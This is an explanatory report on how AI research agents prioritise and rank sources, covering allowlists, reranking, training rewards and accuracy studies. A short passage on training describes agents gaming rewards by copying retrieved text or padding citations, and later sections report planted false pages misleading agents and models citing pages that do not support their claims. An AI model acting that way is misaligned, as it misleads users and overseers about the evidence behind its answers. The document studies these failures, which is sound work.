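Suppose a user asks whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks in people without diabetes. The agent needs a research finding, so it starts with PubMed and looks for systematic reviews and large trials. A strict academic-first order works well here, but less well if the user then asks for the approved dose, which is on the drug label. Papers give the doses researchers tested, which may differ. The skills.cat tiers would not help, since they put peer-reviewed papers and government reports in the same tier.

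Next, suppose the user asks how many people an earthquake displaced last month. PubMed and Semantic Scholar are likely to return studies of earlier earthquakes, some with precise figures for the same region. An agent that always trusts the highest tier could report one of those figures. An agent following the drafted rule starts with news reports and follows them to the disaster agency's latest count. If ten outlets carry the agency's first estimate and one carries a revision, the agent should use the revision, because the ten reports share one origin and are out of date. The skills.cat tiers omit news outlets, so an agent with that list would have to guess where they belong.

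The last user asks whether the `DataFrame.append` method still works in pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The developers removed it in version 2.0, and the release notes record the change. Papers that use pandas, and hundreds of tutorials, may contain code that worked when it was written but fails today. The agent should start with the documentation for the version the user has installed, then check the release notes and, if necessary, the source code. skills.sh has a similar order for software questions, with code repositories and the package registry ahead of documentation pages and web search.

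The only record of a new bug may be a discussion among the developers on GitHub. The skills.cat file puts GitHub discussions in its lowest tier, but in this case they are the closest the agent can get to the original evidence.

Weiss suggests checking cases like these by running the request twice, once restricted to high-quality sources and once unrestricted, and comparing the answers. If the unrestricted answer includes a newer figure or a version change that the restricted one lacks, the restriction is probably too tight for that kind of question.

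### Why repeated claims are hard to discount

Under the clause about disagreements, the agent should count all copies of a claim as one. Experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) suggest that this is difficult for models.

The team gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or other subject. The tables differed in only one detail. For example, one might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose between the two answers. The team showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders to cancel out the effect of position.

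The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user, and measured the change:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when table A is attributed to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

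The models largely agreed in ranking government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The experiment did not include journals or preprints, so it cannot show where models would rank a paper. The closest test compared people with and without academic titles, and the titles had only a small effect.

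The team then set one table from a government source against a contradicting claim from social media, and varied how many tables carried that claim and how many users it came from:

| Support for the weaker claim | Average shift in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two social media users | 33.9 |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users as its sources | 6.2 |

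The number of copies of a table affected the models' preferences far more than the number of sources. Showing the table twice made every model prefer the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user and so added no evidence. When a single table was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government source.

A research agent can easily open four sites that copied the same press release and only one paper that contradicts it. The press release then appears four times in the text the agent works from, and ranking the paper at the top of a tier list may not outweigh that repetition.

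Schuster and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This instruction weakened the effect, but it restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. It worked slightly less well without the sentence about repetition.

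Most models also rarely decline to choose. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, although they had no good way to tell which table was right. An agent may therefore need explicit permission to report both versions, which the drafted rule gives.

Training worked better than instructions alone. The team took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy of it on 1,500 pairs of prompts that were the same except that one repeated a table. The training minimised this quantity:

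L = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's preferences close to the original model's, and the second penalises the copy when a repeated table changes its answer. A short final round of training used only the first term, to preserve the preferences further.

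The team trained the copy with newspapers and named people as sources, then added the credibility instruction and tested it on government and social media sources. When a government source conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated information came from social media posts, the effect fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

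These are large improvements, but they come from one small model and a very artificial task. All 13 models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and most were at least a year old when the study appeared. A current agent that works through a disagreement before answering might do better, but the experiment did not test that. Deleting the duplicate table would also have worked, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, but real web pages seldom copy each other word for word, so software that groups pages by origin before the agent reads them would have to recognise the same claim in different words.

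## Building the preference into search, ranking and training

A written rule works only if the model follows it. The models Schuster and colleagues tested, for example, often kept favouring repeated claims after a prompt told them to ignore repetition. Builders can rely less on written rules by changing the order in which the model's search tools run, which sites can appear in the results, or how those results are ranked. They can also train the model to choose different sources.

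### Searching papers first, or papers and the web together

The most direct way to put scholarly sources first is to give the agent a separate tool for searching papers and run it before any web search. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Tay describes Undermind, a commercial research tool that worked this way in August 2025. It searched papers from Semantic Scholar and built a report from them. The user could then ask follow-up questions in a chat, where the model decided whether to search the web as well. Web searches helped with recent events, such as a new US government memo on open access, and with textbooks and monographs, which Semantic Scholar covers patchily. But these searches were brief and came after the main report, so the tool would have been a poor fit for questions that needed current web pages from the start.

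A closed database of papers makes invented references easier to catch. In one method Tay describes, the database gives each passage an ID and the model cites only that ID. Ordinary software then replaces the ID with the full reference and flags any ID that does not exist. This does not catch unfaithful citations, where the source exists but does not support the claim. Tay estimates that even in the best tools, the source supports only about 80% of cited claims.

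Other systems run several searches and merge the results. The system that Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe draws on three:

1. It compares the question with 234 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and takes the 100 closest.
2. A language model turns the question into keywords. For each one, Semantic Scholar returns the ten most cited matching papers, and the system takes their abstracts.
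3. A web search engine returns ten results from academic platforms such as arXiv and PubMed. The system takes the full text where it is open access and the abstract where it is not.

A second model then scores every passage against the question, and the system keeps at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, the writing model receives the top ten passages. It drafts an answer and writes up to three comments on the draft. If it comments that content is missing, the system searches again with a new query. Finally, the model checks that its citations support its claims.

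This design never searches the open web, because even its web search engine returns only results from academic platforms. If the draft lacks a drug's current price, the system looks for it in more papers. A general agent could use the same self-criticism step to trigger a web search when a second paper search has not filled the gap.

On 100 literature questions in computer science, GPT-4o scored 45.0 without search, 52.4 with passages from the paper collection, and 57.7 with the full system. These results show that searching papers helps with questions about papers, but Asai and colleagues did not run the same system with an open web search, so we can't conclude that searching papers works better than searching the web.

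The agent in *DR Tulu* has a paper search, a Google search and a page reader, and can make up to ten calls in any order. On questions about scientific literature, it used the paper search 90% of the time, although its prompt does not tell it to prefer papers. On a benchmark of general questions, it used web search and browsing about 55% of the time. Web search was also its main tool for health questions, where a strict academic-first rule would have sent it to papers.

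*DR Tulu* also compares this agent with Ai2 ScholarQA, which follows a fixed procedure to summarise scientific literature. The two scored almost the same on literature questions (88.3 for the flexible agent, 87.7 for the fixed system), but the flexible agent did much better on health questions (52.8 against 32.0) and general ones (45.4 against 36.1). The systems run on different models, so the gaps may have other causes, but they are what one would expect if a procedure built for papers handles other questions poorly.

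The United Nations University (UNU) merges results at a later stage. Its *Deep Research Agent* can write a separate report from each search engine's results and have a language model combine the reports. In its guide, UNU suggests pairing a web search engine with an academic one, although the engines it lists, such as Brave and Tavily, are general. The model gives priority to sources cited in several reports, which UNU describes as "information verified by multiple engines". But if two engines return the same page, they have still found only one source. UNU also warns that the combined report may score lower than one of the originals.

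Merging passages before the model writes is probably better than merging finished reports, because software can then remove duplicates and score all the passages on one scale. For an agent that handles all kinds of questions, running both paper and web searches also seems safer than searching in a fixed order. This requires extra calls, but the agent doesn't have to detect when papers are the wrong source. A builder who wants papers searched first can enforce that order by withholding the web tool until a paper search has run.

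### Restricting the agent to approved sites

An allowlist is stricter, because pages from other sites never reach the agent. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, explain in detail how they assembled one. They needed it for a Japanese test in which three annotators judged 1,913 claims from chatbot answers, using only pages from approved sites. The team decided to admit a site only if some outside institution had already vetted it, which produced four groups:

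| Group | What it admits | Who does the vetting | Share of pages shown to annotators | Share of pages they used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Sites under five Japanese domain endings for government, local government, universities, companies and other organisations | The domain registry | 79% | 81% |
| Media | 73 news and publishing organisations | Their trade association | 6% | 7% |
| Companies | 1,029 listed companies | The Tokyo Stock Exchange | 3% | 1% |
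| Wikipedia references | 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections | Wikipedia's editors | 12% | 11% |

The list had 1,397 entries after the team removed overlaps. The first version had only the core and media groups. In a pilot with 219 chatbot answers, annotators needed sources that these groups did not cover, so the team added the other two groups. Any builder can do the same by testing a short list and recording what it blocks.

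The team left out blogs, microblogs and the Japanese publishing platform note.com, because readers often can't tell who wrote a page or who is responsible for it. They also excluded two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the answers, and all PDFs, which would have taken annotators too long to read. The last two exclusions make sense for a test but not for a research agent, because many papers and official reports exist only as PDFs and a good fact-check may be what a user needs.

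For each claim, the team took the top 30 Google results and kept up to ten from a list of approved sites. Claims had 9.42 pages on average, and only two had none. Yet annotators could not settle 559 claims, or 29%. Some of these, such as a claim about a private agreement, were probably impossible to check anywhere, so the 29% does not measure how much useful evidence the list excluded.

University sites supplied 6.6% of the pages shown to annotators and 4.9% of the pages they used, while national government sites supplied 24% and 31%. These figures partly reflect search rank, because annotators went through the pages in order and stopped once they could decide. Even so, a list limited to academic sites would have removed most of the evidence they used. The full list is too restrictive for scientific questions, because international journals and databases can be included only through the Wikipedia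 group. This is a significant gap, since health was the most common topic.

Vetting a site also does not establish that its claims are reliable. A domain registry confirms that a company exists, so a supplement maker's claims about its own product can pass. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that the list cannot distinguish good pages from bad ones on the same site. The agent still has to do that, and some models do it badly. When six models received the passage that settled each claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally. When they had to find the passage among up to ten approved pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best at this.

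Allowlists suit agents with a narrow job, such as answering questions about one country's benefits system. For a general agent, the list would either block needed sources or grow so long that it restricted very little. A blocklist is easier to maintain, but it admits every bad site that nobody has added yet.

### Reordering results by reliability

Reranking keeps weaker sources in the results but moves them down. A simple version gives each result a relevance score and a reliability score between 0 and 1, then combines them:

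score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × reliability

The weight w sets how much reliability matters. Suppose a paper has a relevance of 0.55 and a reliability of 0.95, while a web page has 0.80 and 0.50:

| w | Paper's score | Web page's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.800 |
| 0.20 | 0.630 | 0.740 |
| 0.36 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.650 |

The paper ranks above the web page when w is greater than the relevance gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, which here is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36.

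Adding the scores has a weakness at high values of w. With w at 0.70, a paper with no relevance at all would score 0.665 and beat this web page, which would score 0.590. Multiplying avoids the problem, because a relevance of zero always gives a score of zero. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this method:

score = similarity × λ

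Similarity measures how close a document's meaning is to the query's, and λ is a fixed reliability score for its type of source:

| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

If the web page in the example were a blog, the paper would outrank it, 0.52 to 0.40. A blog needs to be 1.9 times as similar to the query as a peer-reviewed paper to get the same score. That is a heavy penalty for a blog by the developer of the software in question.

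The researchers tested this on 120 health documents and ten queries. The system reordered the 15 documents most similar to each query and kept the top five, since reordering only five would have left the same five documents. The share of the top five that were on topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72. This is surprising because the score measures reliability rather than relevance. The on-topic documents in this collection may have come mostly from highly rated types of source, in which case the gain might not carry over to other collections.

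Ten of the documents were misleading ones that the researchers had planted. On average, these took up 1.6 of the top five places (32%) before reranking and 1.4 (28%) afterwards. The number fell by one for four queries, stayed the same for four, and rose from one to two for the other two, q006 on cancer screening and q010 on whether treatments work. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that reranking pushed down honest documents with low scores and let planted ones move up. For example, a misleading user post with a λ of 0.40 could overtake an honest AI-written page with a λ of 0.30.

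The gain was small, and the test favoured the method because every planted document had a low-scoring label. Planted documents with false, higher-rated labels were harder to push down. With only ten queries, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, nor did they check whether better rankings led to better answers. The gain also depended on the choice of scores. On four of the queries, narrowing the spread between the highest and lowest λ from 0.65 to 0.25 cut the on-topic share from 0.80 to 0.55, barely above the 0.50 without reranking.

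A fixed table also needs someone to label every page by type. A model could rate the sites instead. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, asked five models to score websites and compared the scores with PageRank, a measure based on links from other important sites. Qwen3-32B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with PageRank when it was given only site names and scored them in lists of ten. Adding text from each site lowered the correlation to 0.63, and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B it lowered it from 0.67 to 0.29. Software that uses a model this way should probably give it only the site's name.

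Yao and colleagues also report that choosing documents by authority gave more accurate answers to 120 yes/no questions than choosing them by relevance or usefulness. This is better evidence than a change in ranking, because the test measured the accuracy of answers. But the researchers picked topics where less authoritative sites were likely to mislead, and they mixed strong and weak sites. PageRank, like other measures of popularity, can also favour a famous site over a specialist one.

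Reliability scores can also distinguish between papers. Asai and colleagues add a measure of citation counts to each passage's relevance score. This helps well-known work rank higher, but recent findings may rank lower because new papers have had little time to collect citations.

### Rewarding source choice in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can learn to prefer good sources this way only if its score depends on which sources it uses. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) notes that several well-known search agents, including Search-R1, learned mainly from whether the final answer was correct. An agent scored this way gets full marks for a correct answer even if it came from a content farm.

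Newer rewards depend on evidence, but not necessarily on the quality of its source. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) depends partly on whether cited pages support the agent's claims, so an agent can earn as much for citing a blog as for citing a journal if both support the claim. *SOAR* (2026) calls its training "source-aware", but its reward checks whether the answer matches the kind of evidence the agent said it used, either its own memory or a search.

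*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* also notes that the rewards used to train Search-R1 and similar agents do not measure whether an agent's sources are independent or how it handles conflicts between them. A reward that covered both could help agents discount copied press releases, which is hard to achieve through instructions. It would not train agents to retrieve academic sources first, though, because two independent news reports could score higher than a single paper.

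None of these rewards pays an agent specifically for choosing a paper over a blog post. A blanket reward of that kind would probably be a mistake, because the right source depends on the question. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular task, offer a more flexible way to do it. *DR Tulu* calculates an answer's score as follows:

score = sum of (weight × judge's mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

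A language model scores the agent's answer against a rubric, giving each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. If a user asks for the approved dose of semaglutide, the rubric could give three points for the correct dose and two for citing the drug label. An agent that gave the correct dose but cited a blog would score 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Citing the label instead would raise the score to 1. For a question about heart attacks, the two points could be for citing a systematic review or a large trial.

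Tests in *DR Tulu* support using separate grading criteria for each question. With one general rubric, reinforcement learning barely changed the average score across four benchmarks (54.7 before, 54.8 after), and scores fell on three of them. When a model wrote a rubric for each question after searching the web, the average rose to 56.7. These rubrics covered the whole answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about source criteria.

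The judge also has to apply the criteria consistently. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that models and human experts agreed less often when a criterion was partly met. The training it describes therefore gave no credit for partly meeting a positive criterion and the full penalty for partly breaking a negative one. This scoring would suit a criterion such as "cites the drug label", which an answer either meets or does not.

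Agents can also learn to earn rewards in unintended ways. *DR Tulu* gives the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word, which makes its citations look accurate. If a reward counted scholarly citations, an agent could add papers it had not used. The paper's agent performed about as well when the team switched off a separate citation reward.

The pages an agent sees in training may matter as much as the reward. During reinforcement learning, the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, then switched to the live web for testing. An agent trained this way learns when to look for papers but gets no practice at rejecting content farms.

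### What user votes would teach an agent

Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, so it matters which sources users like. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and chose the one they preferred. The team used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how features of an answer affected its chances of winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of that feature won more often:

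| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| Cites technology sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 |
| Cites community sites and blogs, such as Reddit and Substack | 0.061 |
| Cites social media | 0.057 |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 |

The preference for community sites is small, less than a third of the effect of having more citations, and it may be reasonable. People who want product recommendations or help with software may get better answers from Reddit than from a journal, and only 19% of the requests were for simple facts. One user rejected an answer about sports news that cited Wikipedia and chose one that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

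More worryingly, users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported their claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), probably because few people open the links. These figures come from about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

An agent trained on these votes could therefore learn to write longer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the claims. It might also move away from scholarly sources and towards blogs and social media, but the evidence is weaker. Miroyan and colleagues treated academic journals as a separate category but did not say in their discussion whether users liked or disliked them. The results are also correlations, so community sites may have appeared in answers that users preferred for other reasons.

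Builders can use the questions from such a dataset without using the votes. *DR Tulu* took some of its training questions from Search Arena but scored the answers with rubrics. The agent could then practise on real people's questions without learning to please them with irrelevant citations.

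## Testing whether a priority rule reduces errors

A priority rule can change which sources an agent uses without making its answers more accurate. Testing whether it reduces errors requires running the same agent on the same questions with and without the rule, then checking the answers. No published study seems to have done this for a general research agent with an academic-first rule. Anthropic gave no figures for its advice on content farms, and Asai and colleagues did not test their paper-search system with the open web. The nearest evidence comes mostly from medicine and biology, where several teams have compared open web search with search limited to professional sources.

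### Comparisons in medicine and biology

In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) asked three of Perplexity's search models 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half the questions tested factual knowledge and half described a patient. Each model answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the two sites on an allowlist, one for the academy and one for its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which model or setting had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

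| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The graders could also mark an answer "inaccurate" or "wrong". The allowlist cut Sonar's wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7% of the total. The share of wrong answers hardly changed in the two stronger models, so most of their gain came from partly right answers becoming correct.

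These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the allowlist. The questions came from guidelines published on the two permitted sites, so the allowlist directed the models to the sites containing the answers. Masanneck and colleagues reply that they had paraphrased some of the material, and that OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that searches only biomedical literature, performed about as well. But OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, which is closer to the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web than to their scores with the allowlist. OpenEvidence is also the closest thing in the study to an academic-first agent. It runs on a different system, so the comparison is loose, but its score gives little reason to think that searching the medical literature in general beats searching the web. The team suggests a fairer test, asking the same American questions but allowing only European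 guidelines.

*Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* later used the same questions to test Prof. Valmed, a medical chatbot certified under European rules. The chatbot answered just over 75% correctly, significantly fewer than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro with the two-site allowlist. A general product with a well-chosen allowlist can therefore be more accurate than a specialised medical one.

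A priority rule can't reduce errors much if an agent already makes very few. In *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 98.9% of questions about infection control. When the researchers restricted it to statements from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it scored 97.9%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

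*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tests something closer to academic-first retrieval. The Librarian searches Europe PMC and returns the sentences relevant to a question. The researchers gave a GPT-5.4 agent 91 questions that require the full text of a paper to answer. It got 17.6% right from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with the Librarian.

The gap between web search and the Librarian is about eight questions. The team that ran the test also built the Librarian, and kept only questions whose supporting paper was in Europe PMC. Some of the gain may come from how the tool picks out sentences, since an agent given equally good extracts from web pages might have done just as well. Because every answer was in a paper, the test cannot show what happens when papers are the wrong place to look.

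The choice of scholarly search tool also matters. In another experiment in *EMBL AI Librarian*, a simple agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 419 claims about how proteins and other molecules interact. It agreed with the experts 51% of the time when it searched PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and 66% of the time when it used the Librarian. Both versions used only scholarly sources, yet the 15-point gap between them was larger than the gap between web search and the Librarian in the first experiment.

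*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) suggests one reason why. It tested agents that check biomedical claims using only PubMed. For 64 of the claims, the researchers knew of an abstract that would settle the matter, but pasting the claim into PubMed's search box found that abstract only four times. The agents were allowed four searches per claim and averaged fewer than two. Almost all the papers they cited were real, but an automated judge rated only 66% of one agent's citations and 70% of the other's as relevant. When the researchers gave the same models the right abstracts, accuracy rose to 86% and 79%, 24 and 17 points above the best result with search.

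An academic-first rule could make an agent's citations look better without reducing this problem. These agents would get nearly full marks on a test that only counted scholarly citations.

### Asking for trusted sites and enforcing them

The neurology study enforced its allowlist in the search tool. Asking for trusted sites in a prompt can have much less effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt on an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro a list of trusted sites and told it to prefer them. The team ran 287 questions with and without this part of the prompt. Listed sites received 21% of citations with it and 12% without it.

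The team did not grade these answers for accuracy, and a site missing from the list is not necessarily untrustworthy. But the result matters for testing a priority rule. If errors do not fall, it may be because better sources don't help, or because the agent hardly changed its sources. Testers can check the agent's logs to see which happened.

Einarsson and colleagues also compared web search with a fixed archive of about 670 expert-written articles. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers:

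| Share of reviews | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| The answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| The answer was accurate, counting all answers | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| The answer was accurate, counting only those that addressed the question | 89% | 85% |

The archive dates from 2011 to 2013, and when it had nothing on a question, the agent usually declined to answer. Web search was more accurate across all answers, including refusals. Among answers that addressed the question, the archive was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

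Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read, mostly as untrustworthy, and in 6% of the archive answers. These figures are hard to compare because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. Comparing web answers with and without a flagged source is more useful. Reviewers found no invented claims in 84% of those with a flagged source and 92% of those without. The difference was not significant, but with 187 answers, the study could have missed a real effect of that size. Many answers with doubtful sources still passed the ordinary checks.

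### How one false page misleads an agent

Priority rules are also supposed to help when sources conflict. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks, each in a clean and a noisy version. In one task, the agent has to find out which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate entries and delivery records, which together point to Brindle Components. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The noisy version is identical except for one added document, a short trade-magazine review that falsely claims Orison Fabrication met both conditions.

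The researchers ran five models on all the tasks three times. The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved in the clean version:

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Gave the planted false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
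| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

One false page lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points in the four strong models. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell less only because it could solve few of the tasks even without the false page.

Part of the explanation is that the agents stopped searching too early. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task in the clean version and 4.5 in the noisy one. It found at least one true record every time, but a complete set in only 16 of the 100 noisy tasks, compared with 45 of the clean ones. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false page, it got 91 of 100 right.

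*DRNoise* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false claim, and before each one there is a probability s that it stops and reports the claim as true. If it always answers correctly after finishing the searches, then:

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search and still needs four searches, it gives the false answer 59% of the time. Raising the search limit would not help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

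Early stopping does not explain every failure. In one task, GPT-5.4 had retrieved a record showing that a shipment from the falsely praised supplier was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It also had the records that identified the right supplier, but still gave the false answer.

### Why the stronger prompts overstate what a rule can do

The researchers then tried adding instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. These tests compare single runs, so the starting point is 12 correct answers, not the three-run average of 15.7:

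| Added instruction | Correct, noisy | Gave the planted false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| Make sure the documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Check summaries against the underlying records, and rely on the records if they conflict | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two records before answering | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |

The jump from 12 to 67 is weaker evidence for a rule that puts primary sources first than it looks, because the primary-source instruction was written with knowledge of the trap. It warns the agent about "high-level summaries or briefs that directly state an answer", which exactly describes the planted page. The instruction to cite two records also singles out summaries. *DRNoise* calls both prompts "attack-aware" and does not present them as general defences.

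Distrusting summaries also does less harm in these tasks than it could on the web. In the standard noisy tasks, the page that states the answer outright is always wrong, and the records that disprove it are always available. On the web, a page that states the answer outright may be a drug label or a systematic review, and the records behind it may be patient data that no agent can open. An agent with the stricter instructions might reject a correct answer or keep looking for records it can't get. To measure that harm, a test would need tasks where the summary is right and the records are incomplete or mistaken.

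The general instruction to verify left 72 of 100 answers wrong, and this result is a better guide to what an ordinary rule might achieve. But every question in these tasks has a trap, which is very different from normal use.

The team also varied the type of document containing the false claim. GPT-5.4 gave the false answer about as often when the claim appeared in the trade review (84.0% of cases) as when it appeared in an official audit report (82.7%), but less often when it appeared in an anonymous forum post (54.3%). The forum post was also worded more tentatively, which may account for some of the difference.

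This is a problem for any rule that ranks sources by type. A preference for official documents might help against the forum post, but it would steer the agent towards the false audit. Tracing the claim back to the delivery records would work against all three false pages. None of them was a journal article, so *DRNoise* does not test academic-first retrieval.

### Whether better search can replace reasoning

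Besides adding a priority rule, a builder could improve an agent's sources by using a better search tool or a model that reasons for longer. Jin and colleagues compared these two options using two DeepSeek models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They tested each model with Gensee and with Tavily, the best and worst search tools in their *SourceBench* comparison, and scored the pages the agents cited.

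The published totals do not quite match the weights that the team used in its main comparison. The last column applies those weights to the published scores on the eight measures:

| Model | Search tool | Published total | Total with the main weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| Without reasoning | Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning | Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
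| With reasoning | Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |

In tests by Jin and colleagues, the model without reasoning did clearly worse with Tavily than with Gensee, and reasoning made up for the weaker search tool. Combining Gensee with reasoning was no better than using either one alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that a good search tool can replace reasoning and even outperform it, but the evidence that it outperforms reasoning is a gap of 0.2 points, which reverses under the main weights.

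For example, a user wanted to buy a laptop that met several requirements, and Tavily returned pages that covered only one of them. The model without reasoning used those pages anyway, while the reasoning model searched again for the missing requirements.

A priority rule might likewise help an agent with poor search results and do little for one that already rejects bad pages. The neurology results fit this pattern, since the weakest model gained the most from the allowlist. Builders should therefore test a rule on the agent they plan to use, and again when they change the model or the search tool. However, the experiment scored cited pages, not answers, so it can't show which combination produced the fewest mistakes.

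### Good links with unsupported claims

An agent can cite a good source for a claim that the source doesn't support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often citations fail to support their claims. They had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software extracted each claim with its citation and opened the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

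| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Among the leading companies' models, these four include the lowest and highest shares of supported claims, 39% and 77%. A reader who checks that a few links work and look relevant would find little wrong with any of the four.

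The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model added from general knowledge. The last column also measures only whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as unsupported, and a false claim counts as supported if the cited source contains the same mistake.

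When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, a smaller share of the agents' claims was supported. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The pages remained relevant throughout.

An academic-first rule that makes the agent search two databases before the web will usually add searches. Those extra searches could lead to more unfaithful citations, even if the rule improves the agent's sources.

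*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a much larger sample. The study collected 112,000 answers from ten models to questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. It scored whether each cited source was a suitable type for the subject and, separately, whether the answer reflected what the source contained. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable source 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%.

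GPT-5 would rank well ahead in an audit of source type alone and well behind in an audit of faithfulness alone. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between source type and faithfulness, but the ten models come from five companies, and models from the same company behaved alike. That leaves about five independent cases, which is too few to establish a general trade-off but enough to show that one score cannot substitute for the other.

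Neither score can replace a test of correctness. Jin and colleagues compared nine systems' source scores with their accuracy on multi-step factual questions. GPT-5 ranked first on both, but GPT-4o ranked fourth for sources and last for accuracy.

### A fair test

A builder could test a priority rule as follows:

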